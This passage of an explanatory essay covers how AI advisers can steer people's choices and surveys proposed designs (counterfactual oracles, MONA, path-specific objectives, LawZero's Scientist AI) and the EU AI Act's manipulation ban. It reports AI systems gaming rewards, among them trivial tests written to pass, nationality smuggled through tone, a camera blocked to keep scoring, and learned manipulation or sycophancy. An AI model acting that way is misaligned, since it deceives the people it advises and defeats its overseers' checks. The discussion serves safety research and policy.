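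The same problem arises when there is a right answer. If nine offices are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all copy a model that is right 70% of the time, that figure falls to 70%. A model that was right 95% of the time would beat the independent offices, so using the same adviser can still be the better choice. But when that model was wrong, every office would be wrong, and there would be no disagreement to prompt a second look.

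Retraining could make this worse if developers counted nine acceptances of the same advice as nine separate confirmations. Real offices differ in staff, data and local pressures, so they would probably agree less often than in these examples. The 86% figure also describes individuals, and whole organisations may behave differently.

### A right to overrule that nobody can use

Suppose a benefits office has 20 caseworkers who together decide 400 claims a week, spending two hours on each claim. The office introduces an AI that reads each file and recommends a decision, and checking a recommendation takes 24 minutes. Four caseworkers can now handle all the claims, so when the other 16 leave, the office doesn't replace them.

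The rules still allow a caseworker to overrule the AI on any claim. But deciding a claim from scratch still takes two hours, so the four caseworkers could do this for at most 80 claims a week, even if they did nothing else. The office can therefore reject any one recommendation, but it can no longer reject most of them. This repeats the mistake about the route planner, in an organisation that may no longer have the staff to correct it.

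Skills may then disappear as well, because new caseworkers who have only checked recommendations never learn to decide a claim alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related process that can begin before the AI arrives. When people expect AI to take over a task, employers and workers have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely.

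### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that such losses could add up until humanity permanently loses control of its future, without any AI seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to give them a say.

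If AI does more of the work and the thinking, people lose both kinds of influence. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' support less. Losses in one area also spread to others, as when companies use their growing wealth to shape the laws that govern them. Eventually people might be unable to affect what happens or even meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

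Most of this argument concerns AI that does people's jobs, so it applies only partly to advisers. An AI that only gives advice still needs people to drive lorries and sign contracts, and those people still earn wages and can strike. Advice mainly replaces their judgement. Sharma and colleagues suggest how that could matter before AI competes with people directly. If people with AI assistants work faster than people without them, they will win more business. Work that reflects human values less well could then spread, even though a person approves all of it.

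The evidence is much stronger for the early steps towards catastrophe than for the later ones. Experiments show that people follow biased advice and that their own judgement can shift towards it, and the Claude data show that some people hand over important personal decisions. The evidence that dependence grows over months is weaker because it rests mainly on self-ratings. The study of cancer specialists gives some reason to think that institutions could lose the ability to decide without AI. It is conjecture that competition would force most institutions to give up oversight, that losses in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce each other, and that nobody could reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues support these later steps with economic and historical reasoning rather than measurements of the process.

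### Objections

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario treats technology as advancing under its own momentum while society does little to resist, and that all the feedback in it makes matters worse. In real societies, people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which can slow a technology or change its course. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and act together, but answer that AI would also weaken the institutions they would need to do so, since companies that profit from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

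Jedlička objects mainly to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, and accepts that resistance could bring serious social conflict and abrupt changes of direction.

Resistance to AI depends largely on whether people can see the harm. Claude's users gave worse ratings when they had acted on its advice and regretted it, a small example of the corrective feedback that Jedlička expects. But users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings, and Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them. Resistance therefore seems more likely when people lose their jobs to AI than when it gradually changes what they believe.

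Competition between advisers could also limit any one adviser's influence. If a bank's AI misleads customers, a rival can offer a better one, and offices that use different models are less likely to make the same mistake. Competition works best when customers can find out which adviser was right. When they can't, the advisers compete for approval instead, and judging by the Claude ratings, users sometimes approve of wrong answers. Different models may also share biases if developers train them on similar data.

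Courts, auditors and elections may offer better protection, because they don't depend on each user noticing a problem. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions and find a bias that no single caseworker could see. But auditors need to reach their conclusions without relying on the model they are checking, and someone must have the power to act on what they find.

The pace of adoption is another reason for doubt. Individuals have taken up AI quickly. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults report using it daily. But it would be a much bigger change for a government department to become unable to function without AI, and large institutions tend to move slowly. Slow adoption alone wouldn't prevent a gradual loss of control, but uneven adoption might help. As long as some hospitals, courts and countries work without AI advice,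 researchers can compare their decisions with those of institutions that depend on it, and some people will still know how to do the work.

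## When is adapting to people's responses good advising, and when is it manipulation?

Good doctors and teachers also change what they say when people don't respond. A doctor whose patient has stopped taking a drug asks why, and may suggest a smaller dose or explain the benefits differently. A teacher whose students look confused tries another example. A doctor who repeated the same advice at every appointment would be worse, so learning from whether people follow advice isn't a fault in itself.

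The diabetes trial somewhat supports this objection, because patients seemed to respond to different messages. In an exploratory analysis of the 29 patients who received texts, Lauffenburger and colleagues found that nine took their medicine most reliably after texts reporting how often they had taken it that week. Four did best after either those reports or texts mentioning loved ones, and 16 responded about equally to all the texts. With groups this small, the differences may partly be due to chance, but a single standard text could well have helped some patients less.

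### Advice that allows for refusal

An adviser can use a record of refusals without trying to reduce them. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), like Oberman, model a person who follows only some recommendations. They show that the best advice for such a person can differ from the best decision.

Suppose a strong treatment has two stages. Completing both gains a patient 10 units of health, but stopping after the first loses 10. A mild treatment has one stage and gains 4. The adviser should recommend the strong treatment to a patient who follows all advice. But if a patient follows each recommendation 60% of the time, recommending the strong treatment gains only 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2 units on average, while recommending the mild one gains 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The mild treatment is the better recommendation for anyone who follows advice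 less than 70% of the time. In this case, the adviser uses data about patients' responses to change what it recommends rather than to push harder for the same treatment.

People may also refuse advice because it is wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and colleagues, in which workers packed some orders in smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended. The algorithm hadn't accounted for items that fold or compress. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders where workers seemed likely to overrule the algorithm. Workers then departed from the recommendations 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%, which suggests that they followed the advice more often because it had improved.

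*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of saying nothing. Its system estimates how likely a person is to follow a given piece of advice in a given situation. The system's score is the quality of the person's results, and in one version it loses a fixed amount β each time it gives advice. In that version, the best policy is to advise only when doing so, and advising well from then on, would improve the person's results by at least β compared with leaving them alone. The system may therefore stay silent with an expert who needs no help, or with someone who does badly but is unlikely to follow the advice.

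The machine in this model does not try to change how people decide, because Chen and colleagues assume that nothing it says can affect people's willingness to follow advice. They also prove that the best achievable results never get worse as that willingness rises. So if some wordings could raise it, the same score could reward the machine for using them. This would be good if the score measured what the person cares about, but dangerous if it didn't.

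### An adviser that speaks a third of the time

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a selective adviser on 1,096 online participants. Participants first estimated on their own the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would commit another crime or fail to appear in court if released before trial. In one group, a program then decided whether to show them an algorithm's estimate, and anyone who saw it could revise their answer.

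The researchers trained this program on 6,250 earlier human estimates to recognise when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth. Its training rewarded it for spotting mistakes, not for getting people to accept its advice. It also had no control over the algorithm's estimates, so it couldn't exaggerate a risk to persuade someone.

The program showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect (one minus the squared error), participants scored 0.719 without advice, 0.770 when they always saw the estimate and 0.781 with the selective adviser. With selective advice, participants rated 23% of harmless defendants as high-risk, down from 38% with constant advice. But they rated 51% of the defendants who broke their release terms as low-risk, up from 42%. A court that worried more about releasing dangerous people might therefore prefer constant advice.

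People who always saw the algorithm's estimates came to imitate them, even in the answers they gave before seeing them. Without advice, participants put the risk at zero in 10.5% of cases, and those answers were more accurate than their average answer. The algorithm never gave a zero, and participants who saw all its estimates almost stopped giving zeros too, so they lost a kind of answer they had been good at. Participants with the selective adviser gave zeros in 11.0% of cases. An adviser can therefore change people's judgement without any incentive to do so, as the biased network did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment.

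People were also more likely to follow advice when it was rare. When the algorithm disagreed with them, participants adopted its exact figure 73.5% of the time with the selective adviser and 30.5% of the time with constant advice. Better timing may explain part of this gap, but in a group that received advice at random moments, people who got it less often were also more likely to follow it. This added influence helped when the advice was good, but an adviser scored on how often people follow its advice could also learn to stay silent to have more influence later. The participants weren't judges, who might react differently.

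In all of these systems, a refusal can be the right outcome. A good doctor who has explained the risks and hears an informed "no" can stop there. If an adviser is scored on uptake, that "no" counts as a failure even if the patient has good reasons. But we can't tell from this difference whether a particular message is manipulative.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss how to measure each one but don't settle on a definition.

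Suppose a health app recommends that Omar, who has two young children, take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. He ignores the message. A week later the app sends another message saying, truthfully, that some men who put off treatment die before their children grow up. Omar starts taking the drug.

The app has an incentive to change Omar's decision if its developers score it on uptake, but it could also have one if they scored it on his health. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless without that incentive. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, for example when a chatbot imitates manipulative passages in the novels it was trained on.

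Carroll and colleagues say a system has "intent" if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. One possible check is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The app shows intent by this check if it would have written about money had that worked better on men like Omar, but not if it sends the same second message to everyone who ignores the first. However, even a program with only two counters, like the one in the treatment example, might show intent by this check. Leaving intent out has a drawback too, because a single random message that happened to mislead someone could then count as manipulation.

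Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Omar can see that the app is recommending a drug, but he probably doesn't know that it chose this wording because he had ignored a plainer one. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. They find no general rule for how much a person has to know. Few users understand how any AI chooses its words, so almost all AI advice would be covert under a strict standard.

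Under one proposed definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. By that definition, the message helped Omar if the statin prevents a heart attack, but harmed him if he was at low risk and the drug gives him muscle pain. The answer also depends on whether we compare the message with silence, with a second plain message or with a visit to his doctor. Some people would say that bypassing Omar's judgement harms him even if the drug does him good.

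Covertness probably comes closest to separating the doctor from the app. A doctor could say, "I mentioned your children because the figures didn't seem to matter to you", and the conversation could continue. Developers could test the app by telling half its users why they got a particular message and checking whether fewer of them follow the advice. A large fall would suggest that the message had worked partly because people didn't know why they got it. No fall would prove less, since the investors who knew about the bank's interest still followed its chatbot.

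### When advice changes what a person wants

Harm is harder to judge when advice changes the preferences we would use to judge that advice. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot how to spend her evenings, and it can encourage her to take up chess. The invented scores out of 10 below show how much she would value each kind of evening.

| | Evenings with friends | Evenings of chess |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's preferences now | 8 | 2 |
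| Her preferences after six months of chess | 3 | 9 |

The advice takes Maya from 8 to 2 by her present preferences, but from 3 to 9 by her later ones. If developers score the chatbot on her later preferences, it can do well by turning her into someone who approves of its advice. If they use her present preferences, it will never suggest something she doesn't yet enjoy, which would rule out a good deal of education.

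If the example were about online gambling instead of chess, most people would side with the earlier Maya, even though the numbers in the table would be the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* likewise points out that the mathematical description of its own examples may not determine which preferences deserve authority.

Using a person's earlier preferences isn't neutral either, because which preferences count as earlier depends on when the system starts interacting with the person. In one of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system showed them to him. A system that starts at this point and serves his initial preferences won't show him any. But if it starts when he is already a believer, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he later begins to doubt them.

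Judging each moment by Bob's preferences at the time doesn't help. The first exposure scores −100 because he still dislikes it, but each later one scores +100. After three rounds the total is +100, so a system that looks at least that far ahead will convert him.

The paper compares eight ways of scoring a system when preferences can change, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One cautious rule allows influence only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences they could come to have. A maths tutor could pass if the pupil would value the lessons both before and after learning. The chess advice fails because it goes against Maya's present preferences, so the chatbot would have to say nothing.

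Asking for consent helps but doesn't remove the difficulty. The paper describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. The assistant can't obey both requests. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes should count.

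### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes, and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike rules that rely on a person making the final decision, it applies even though the person does make it. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

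1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define "manipulative technique", but the Commission takes it to mean one that is designed or objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. This covers influence that people notice but can't resist, as well as covert influence. Persuasion, including appeals to emotion, remains lawful if its aims are disclosed and people are given accurate information.

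The harm condition excludes many cases from the ban. The harm to someone's physical or mental health or finances must be significant, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. For example, the Commission says the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the temporary discomfort is minor compared with the benefit. For a similar reason, the ban probably wouldn't cover Omar's app if the statin suited him, even if the message about his children was manipulative.

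The Commission says the ban covers steering that a system learned without anyone intending it. It cites Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper and gives the example of a system that learns to game human feedback through manipulation. Another of its examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. On this reading, the ban could apply to a chatbot that had learned to hide the danger of skipping a transplant drug, if a company released it to real patients. But the Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm.

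Lawyers and researchers disagree about the word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees with the Commission that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the word implies a need for absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, and that chatbots which adapt to users' expectations in misleading ways will very likely fall outside the ban. The Act's phrase "objective, or the effect" doesn't settle this, because it describes the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" describes the technique. The Commission's reading better fits the Act's aim of protecting people, since a learned technique can do as much damage as a planned one. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence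 (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Authorities would also need evidence that the technique was likely to change people's decisions. A single patient can rarely provide it, but a developer that has compared different wordings may have it in its records.

The law is harder to apply to reliance that grows slowly. The Commission counts cumulative effects and mentions companion apps that make people emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. But if an adviser spent a year building reliance through harmless recommendations, an authority might find no significant harm to act on until the advice turned bad.

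## Can an adviser be built that has no reason to steer?

The EU's ban applies to manipulation by systems already on sale or in use. Developers can act earlier by making sure that changing what people do would not raise the adviser's score. The old satellite navigation unit meets this condition, but only because it never learns from its users. Researchers have proposed several designs that keep some learning, each of which cuts or weakens a different link in the feedback loop and gives up some usefulness.

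### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assumed the worst about an oracle. Theirs could be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. They proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can later measure, such as a company's profit.
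2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually people do see it. In that case the oracle scores zero whatever it answered, and the operators switch it off before anyone reads a word.
4. Occasionally, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores the answer against what happened.

The score is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

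where I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Answers that people read can't earn anything, and answers that earn something can't influence anyone. The best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

Suppose an AI answers 10,000 questions about the chance of a run on various banks, and the system hides 1% of the answers. People read about 9,900 answers, and the AI's score depends on the other 100. Suppose also that each bank has a 5% chance of a run if depositors read nothing or read a forecast of 5%, but a 98% chance if they read a forecast of 98%.

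| Forecast for every bank | Total expected squared error if people read all 10,000 answers and all count | Total expected squared error if only the 100 hidden answers count |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 4.75 |
| 98% | 196 | 91.2 |

Ordinary scoring gives the forecast that causes the bank runs a better score than the honest one. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on forecasts that are hidden from people. Hidden forecasts can't cause runs, so most of those banks survive, and the forecast that would have caused the runs has about 19 times the error of the honest one. The oracle learns slowly, however, because 10,000 questions provide only 100 training examples. Hiding more answers would speed up learning but leave more people without a reply.

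Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a very small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was heading for a profit of 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised it to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true exactly, but the network couldn't learn this because it was trained only on results from companies whose forecasts stayed hidden.

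The oracle is therefore best suited to predicting events that its answer doesn't affect, such as next month's rainfall, and is much less useful for advice. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is meaningful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. The oracle also can't learn which explanation helps patients decide well, because the evidence is what patients do after reading the explanation. Training on that evidence would restore the link that the design removes.

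Another difficulty is that a person whose answer disappears will want to ask again, perhaps using a second oracle. If people will probably read the second answer, the first oracle's best forecast has to allow for the second answer's effects, so it no longer describes a world without forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. In a discussion of Armstrong's forum post *Oracle paper*, one reader suggested the oracle could instead assume that all its future answers would be hidden too. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a very improbable world full of frustrated users. With a 1% hiding rate, the system would hide three answers in a row only once in a million times.

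Another reader pointed out that an oracle whose goal extends beyond the current question could give a dangerous answer every time until somebody read one. Armstrong replied that developers can define the score to cover only one question. The reader thought this assumed that the AI would behave. That worry is reasonable, because in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the learners' own short-term scores discouraged sacrifices, but an outer layer of selection rewarded those sacrifices. The design also needs an automatic scoring system that the AI can't tamper with, and people can't check the hidden answers for tampering without reading them.

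### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may learn from answers that people read, but it can only choose from a fixed list that its operators consider safe. For example, it could predict which of 20 companies' shares will do best next week. It would score 1 if the company it picked came first, 0 if it came last, and evenly spaced values for the places in between. It can also learn from the results of following its advice. If it recommended a research project, a funder could judge that choice by paying for the project and another drawn at random, then comparing them.

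The list limits how much harm one answer can do but does not remove the feedback loop. The oracle could still gain by naming a company whose shares will rise because investors hear the recommendation. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Even a list of two answers, such as the plain and alarming wordings from the treatment example, can leave the oracle room to steer.

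Operators also can't safely avoid the limits of a short list by combining oracles. Suppose they consider any message of up to five bits safe and ask two oracles for one half each of a ten-bit answer. If they can't check the first half before reading the second, the two halves together could form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke report no experiments with this design.

### Approval given in advance

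Developers could also let people read and act on every answer but keep what they do out of the score. This is roughly what Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours steps that lead to a high total reward, including rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA trains each step on

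immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

For a medical adviser, a panel of doctors could grade each message on how much it is likely to help, before the patient responds. The patient's decision would then have no effect on training. In Oberman's model, MONA would also remove the incentive to build reliance, because approval in later rounds wouldn't count.

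Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

- **Coding:** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned points for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, thorough tests.
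- **Loans:** the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to pass on nationality through its tone. In one case, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.
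- **Blocks:** a simple program earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game after the first block. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera and push in a second block. With MONA it didn't.

The loan experiment also showed that the protection can easily fail. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a fixed copy of the model got by finishing the task, the hidden signals about nationality came back. So the doctors in the example would have to grade messages without knowing how many patients had followed similar ones, or at least without letting that influence their grades.

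MONA doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and the alarming wording is another. If the doctors find that wording persuasive and don't see the harm, training will favour it. The system can also gain by impressing the doctors, and if the patients themselves grade the messages, it may again learn to flatter them.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss a competing proposal by Liang and colleagues, who try to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of the advice's consequences. This should help raters notice advice that sounds good but turns out badly. But it makes the score depend on outcomes again, which could reward tricks spread over several steps. Developers may have to decide whether sycophancy or these multi-step tricks worry them more.

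A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. A MONA-trained program would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring would be enough for the systems of early 2025, so they didn't recommend MONA for them. They tested it on a commercial language model, but those tasks had only two steps each and didn't involve advising people.

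### Leaving some kinds of influence out of the score

A health service might want to reward an adviser when patients take a medicine because they understand it better, but not when they take it out of fear. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to make this distinction. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The system's score leaves out any benefit that arises by changing the delicate part:

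score of an action = expected reward if the system takes that action but the delicate part stays as a default action would have left it.

In their simplest example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, meaning they calculate the score as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot can still use the short way.

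In the treatment example, developers could treat fear as delicate and use the plain wording as the default. They would then estimate how many patients would take the treatment after reading the alarming message if it frightened them only as much as the plain one does. If both messages contain the same facts, the estimate would be 40 in 100, the same as for the plain message, and training would not favour the alarming one. This method generalises the redesign that scores a recommender by the clicks it would get if users' opinions stayed the same.

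Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on small neural networks in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to earn loyalty by giving good service. Users' interests drifted less, the recommender was about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, and even random recommendations had this effect. So removing the incentive to change people is enough only if accidental changes are mostly harmless.

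The calculation also depends on outcomes nobody can observe, such as how a patient who read the alarming message would have felt after the plain one. Developers have to estimate these outcomes from a model, and beyond a single step even experiments can't generally determine them without further assumptions. Developers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they include all of a pupil's beliefs, a maths tutor gets no credit for teaching anything.

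Another approach lets the system benefit from changing preferences but adds a penalty. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders trained with and without one. They judged the recommendations by three sets of preferences. In one comparison on simulated users, the scores were:

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
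|---|---|---|
| Those users had by then | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Those users started with | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, users liked what they saw, but only because their preferences had changed. The penalty lowered the score based on their later preferences by about a seventh, but greatly improved the other two scores. For a real service, that drop might mean lost revenue. The penalty would also apply to the chatbot that introduced Maya to chess.

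### A predictor without goals

The main safeguard in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is that training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. Their 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested asking the AI for predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. The answers would be much like those of a counterfactual oracle and would have the same drawback when used as advice.

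*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) revises the plan and gives a formal argument for its safety. Bengio and many of his co-authors work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025. Oberman is also a co-author. The core of the system is a "Predictor", which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training follows two main rules.

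One rule is that the developers record "someone wrote that X" separately from "X is true" in the data. The Predictor can then learn why people flatter, threaten or lie without learning to imitate them, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate them when it learns to continue human text.

The other rule, consequence-invariance, restricts feedback. Training compares the Predictor only with a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward, rank or select versions by what happened after people used their answers. The rule even forbids choosing between two saved versions by their error rates in live use. It would have ruled out the company test that favoured the adviser that underrated option A.

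The Predictor can still learn how people respond to advice. Observations made after release can go into the data for a later version, which could then estimate that 70 patients in 100 would accept treatment after an alarming message. But no version gets a higher score for causing them to accept it. This is what Bengio and colleagues mean when they argue that a system can predict without having goals. Later data would still contain the effects of earlier answers, as Google's driving records do.

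If more than one forecast would come true once published, a separate program chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, the rule could be to publish whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to fewer runs. That is much better than letting the choice depend on which outcome is easier to predict, but somebody has to write the rule. The whole system would still steer depositors, but openly.

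The program also uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would make some listed harm more likely than withholding it would. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. If the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm from answering, the system withholds the answer. A cautious threshold would also block answers to some harmless questions.

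The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious plot would require many coordinated underestimates of harm, and that C is small because training doesn't reward such a pattern. They haven't measured either number for a real system.

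Their argument covers harm from goals hidden in the Predictor, but not from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. People could also become dependent on the Predictor even if its answers were honest. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people lost their skills by relying on an AI that had no score.

Critics object, much as Tallinn did, that people can build an agent around a harmless predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't cover such agents. Some critics also doubt that the distinction between predicting and pursuing goals would hold in a very capable system, which might contain a hidden process with its own aims and with knowledge that never appears in the system's stated reasoning. Bengio and colleagues reply that causing serious harm through such a process would require a kind of coordinated error that is rare according to their theorem, but they acknowledge that they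 haven't fully solved how to draw out a model's knowledge. *AI Safety* (2026) supports using Scientist AI to supervise other systems, but calls for independent checks and operating controls around it.

The project gained government and industry support in 2026. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the project's main components at scale.

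The technical evidence is at an earlier stage. The safety paper states what the sorting of claims and facts must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions. LawZero's *Research* describes tests of whether open language models with 8 to 32 billion adjustable numbers can detect interference with their own internal activity, but these weren't tests of a trained Scientist AI.

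### Will anyone choose the safer adviser?

Even a design that works can lose its users to a rival that learns from results. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that responds partly to Karnofsky, the writer Gwern Branwen argues more generally that AI systems that act will be worth more than tools, because people want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a means of arriving. Waiting for human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the time needed for each trade on a stock exchange, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of trading.

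Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem will learn more efficiently than one that can't. An agent can also behave exactly like a tool when acting wouldn't help, so in principle it can always do at least as well.

Google Maps is one of Branwen's examples too. So many drivers follow its directions that the directions change the traffic, and a planner that finds the best route for each driver separately can make everyone's journey slower. A planner that took its own influence into account could spread the cars over several roads, but learning to do this would be much harder without feedback about that influence.

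Companies face commercial pressure to train advisers on how people respond. Programmers accepted Cursor's suggestions more often after the company trained its model on their responses, and a competitor that refused to use such data would have had to find another way to improve as much. *Aren't AIs just tools?* likewise attributes the development of agents to business sense and user demand.

One reply is that tools and agents can specialise. Today's language models get much of their ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text. A large predictor could supply the knowledge while a smaller program that people can inspect takes the actions. Bengio and colleagues' plan to use Scientist AI as a check on agents follows the same idea. The predictor wouldn't need to outperform the agents it checks, though companies would have to accept some delays and refusals. Plenty of software, such as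 the spreadsheets accountants use, also stays passive because people like it that way.

Branwen's claim that an agent can always match a tool also assumes that the score measures what people want. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, ordinary training produced programs that scored higher but were worse. A system with more ways to raise a faulty score can easily be less useful to its users. But buyers will choose the safer design for this reason only if they can tell which system is more useful. A hospital that compares patients' health might choose the adviser with the plain wording, while one that compares uptake or satisfaction might choose its rival. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.
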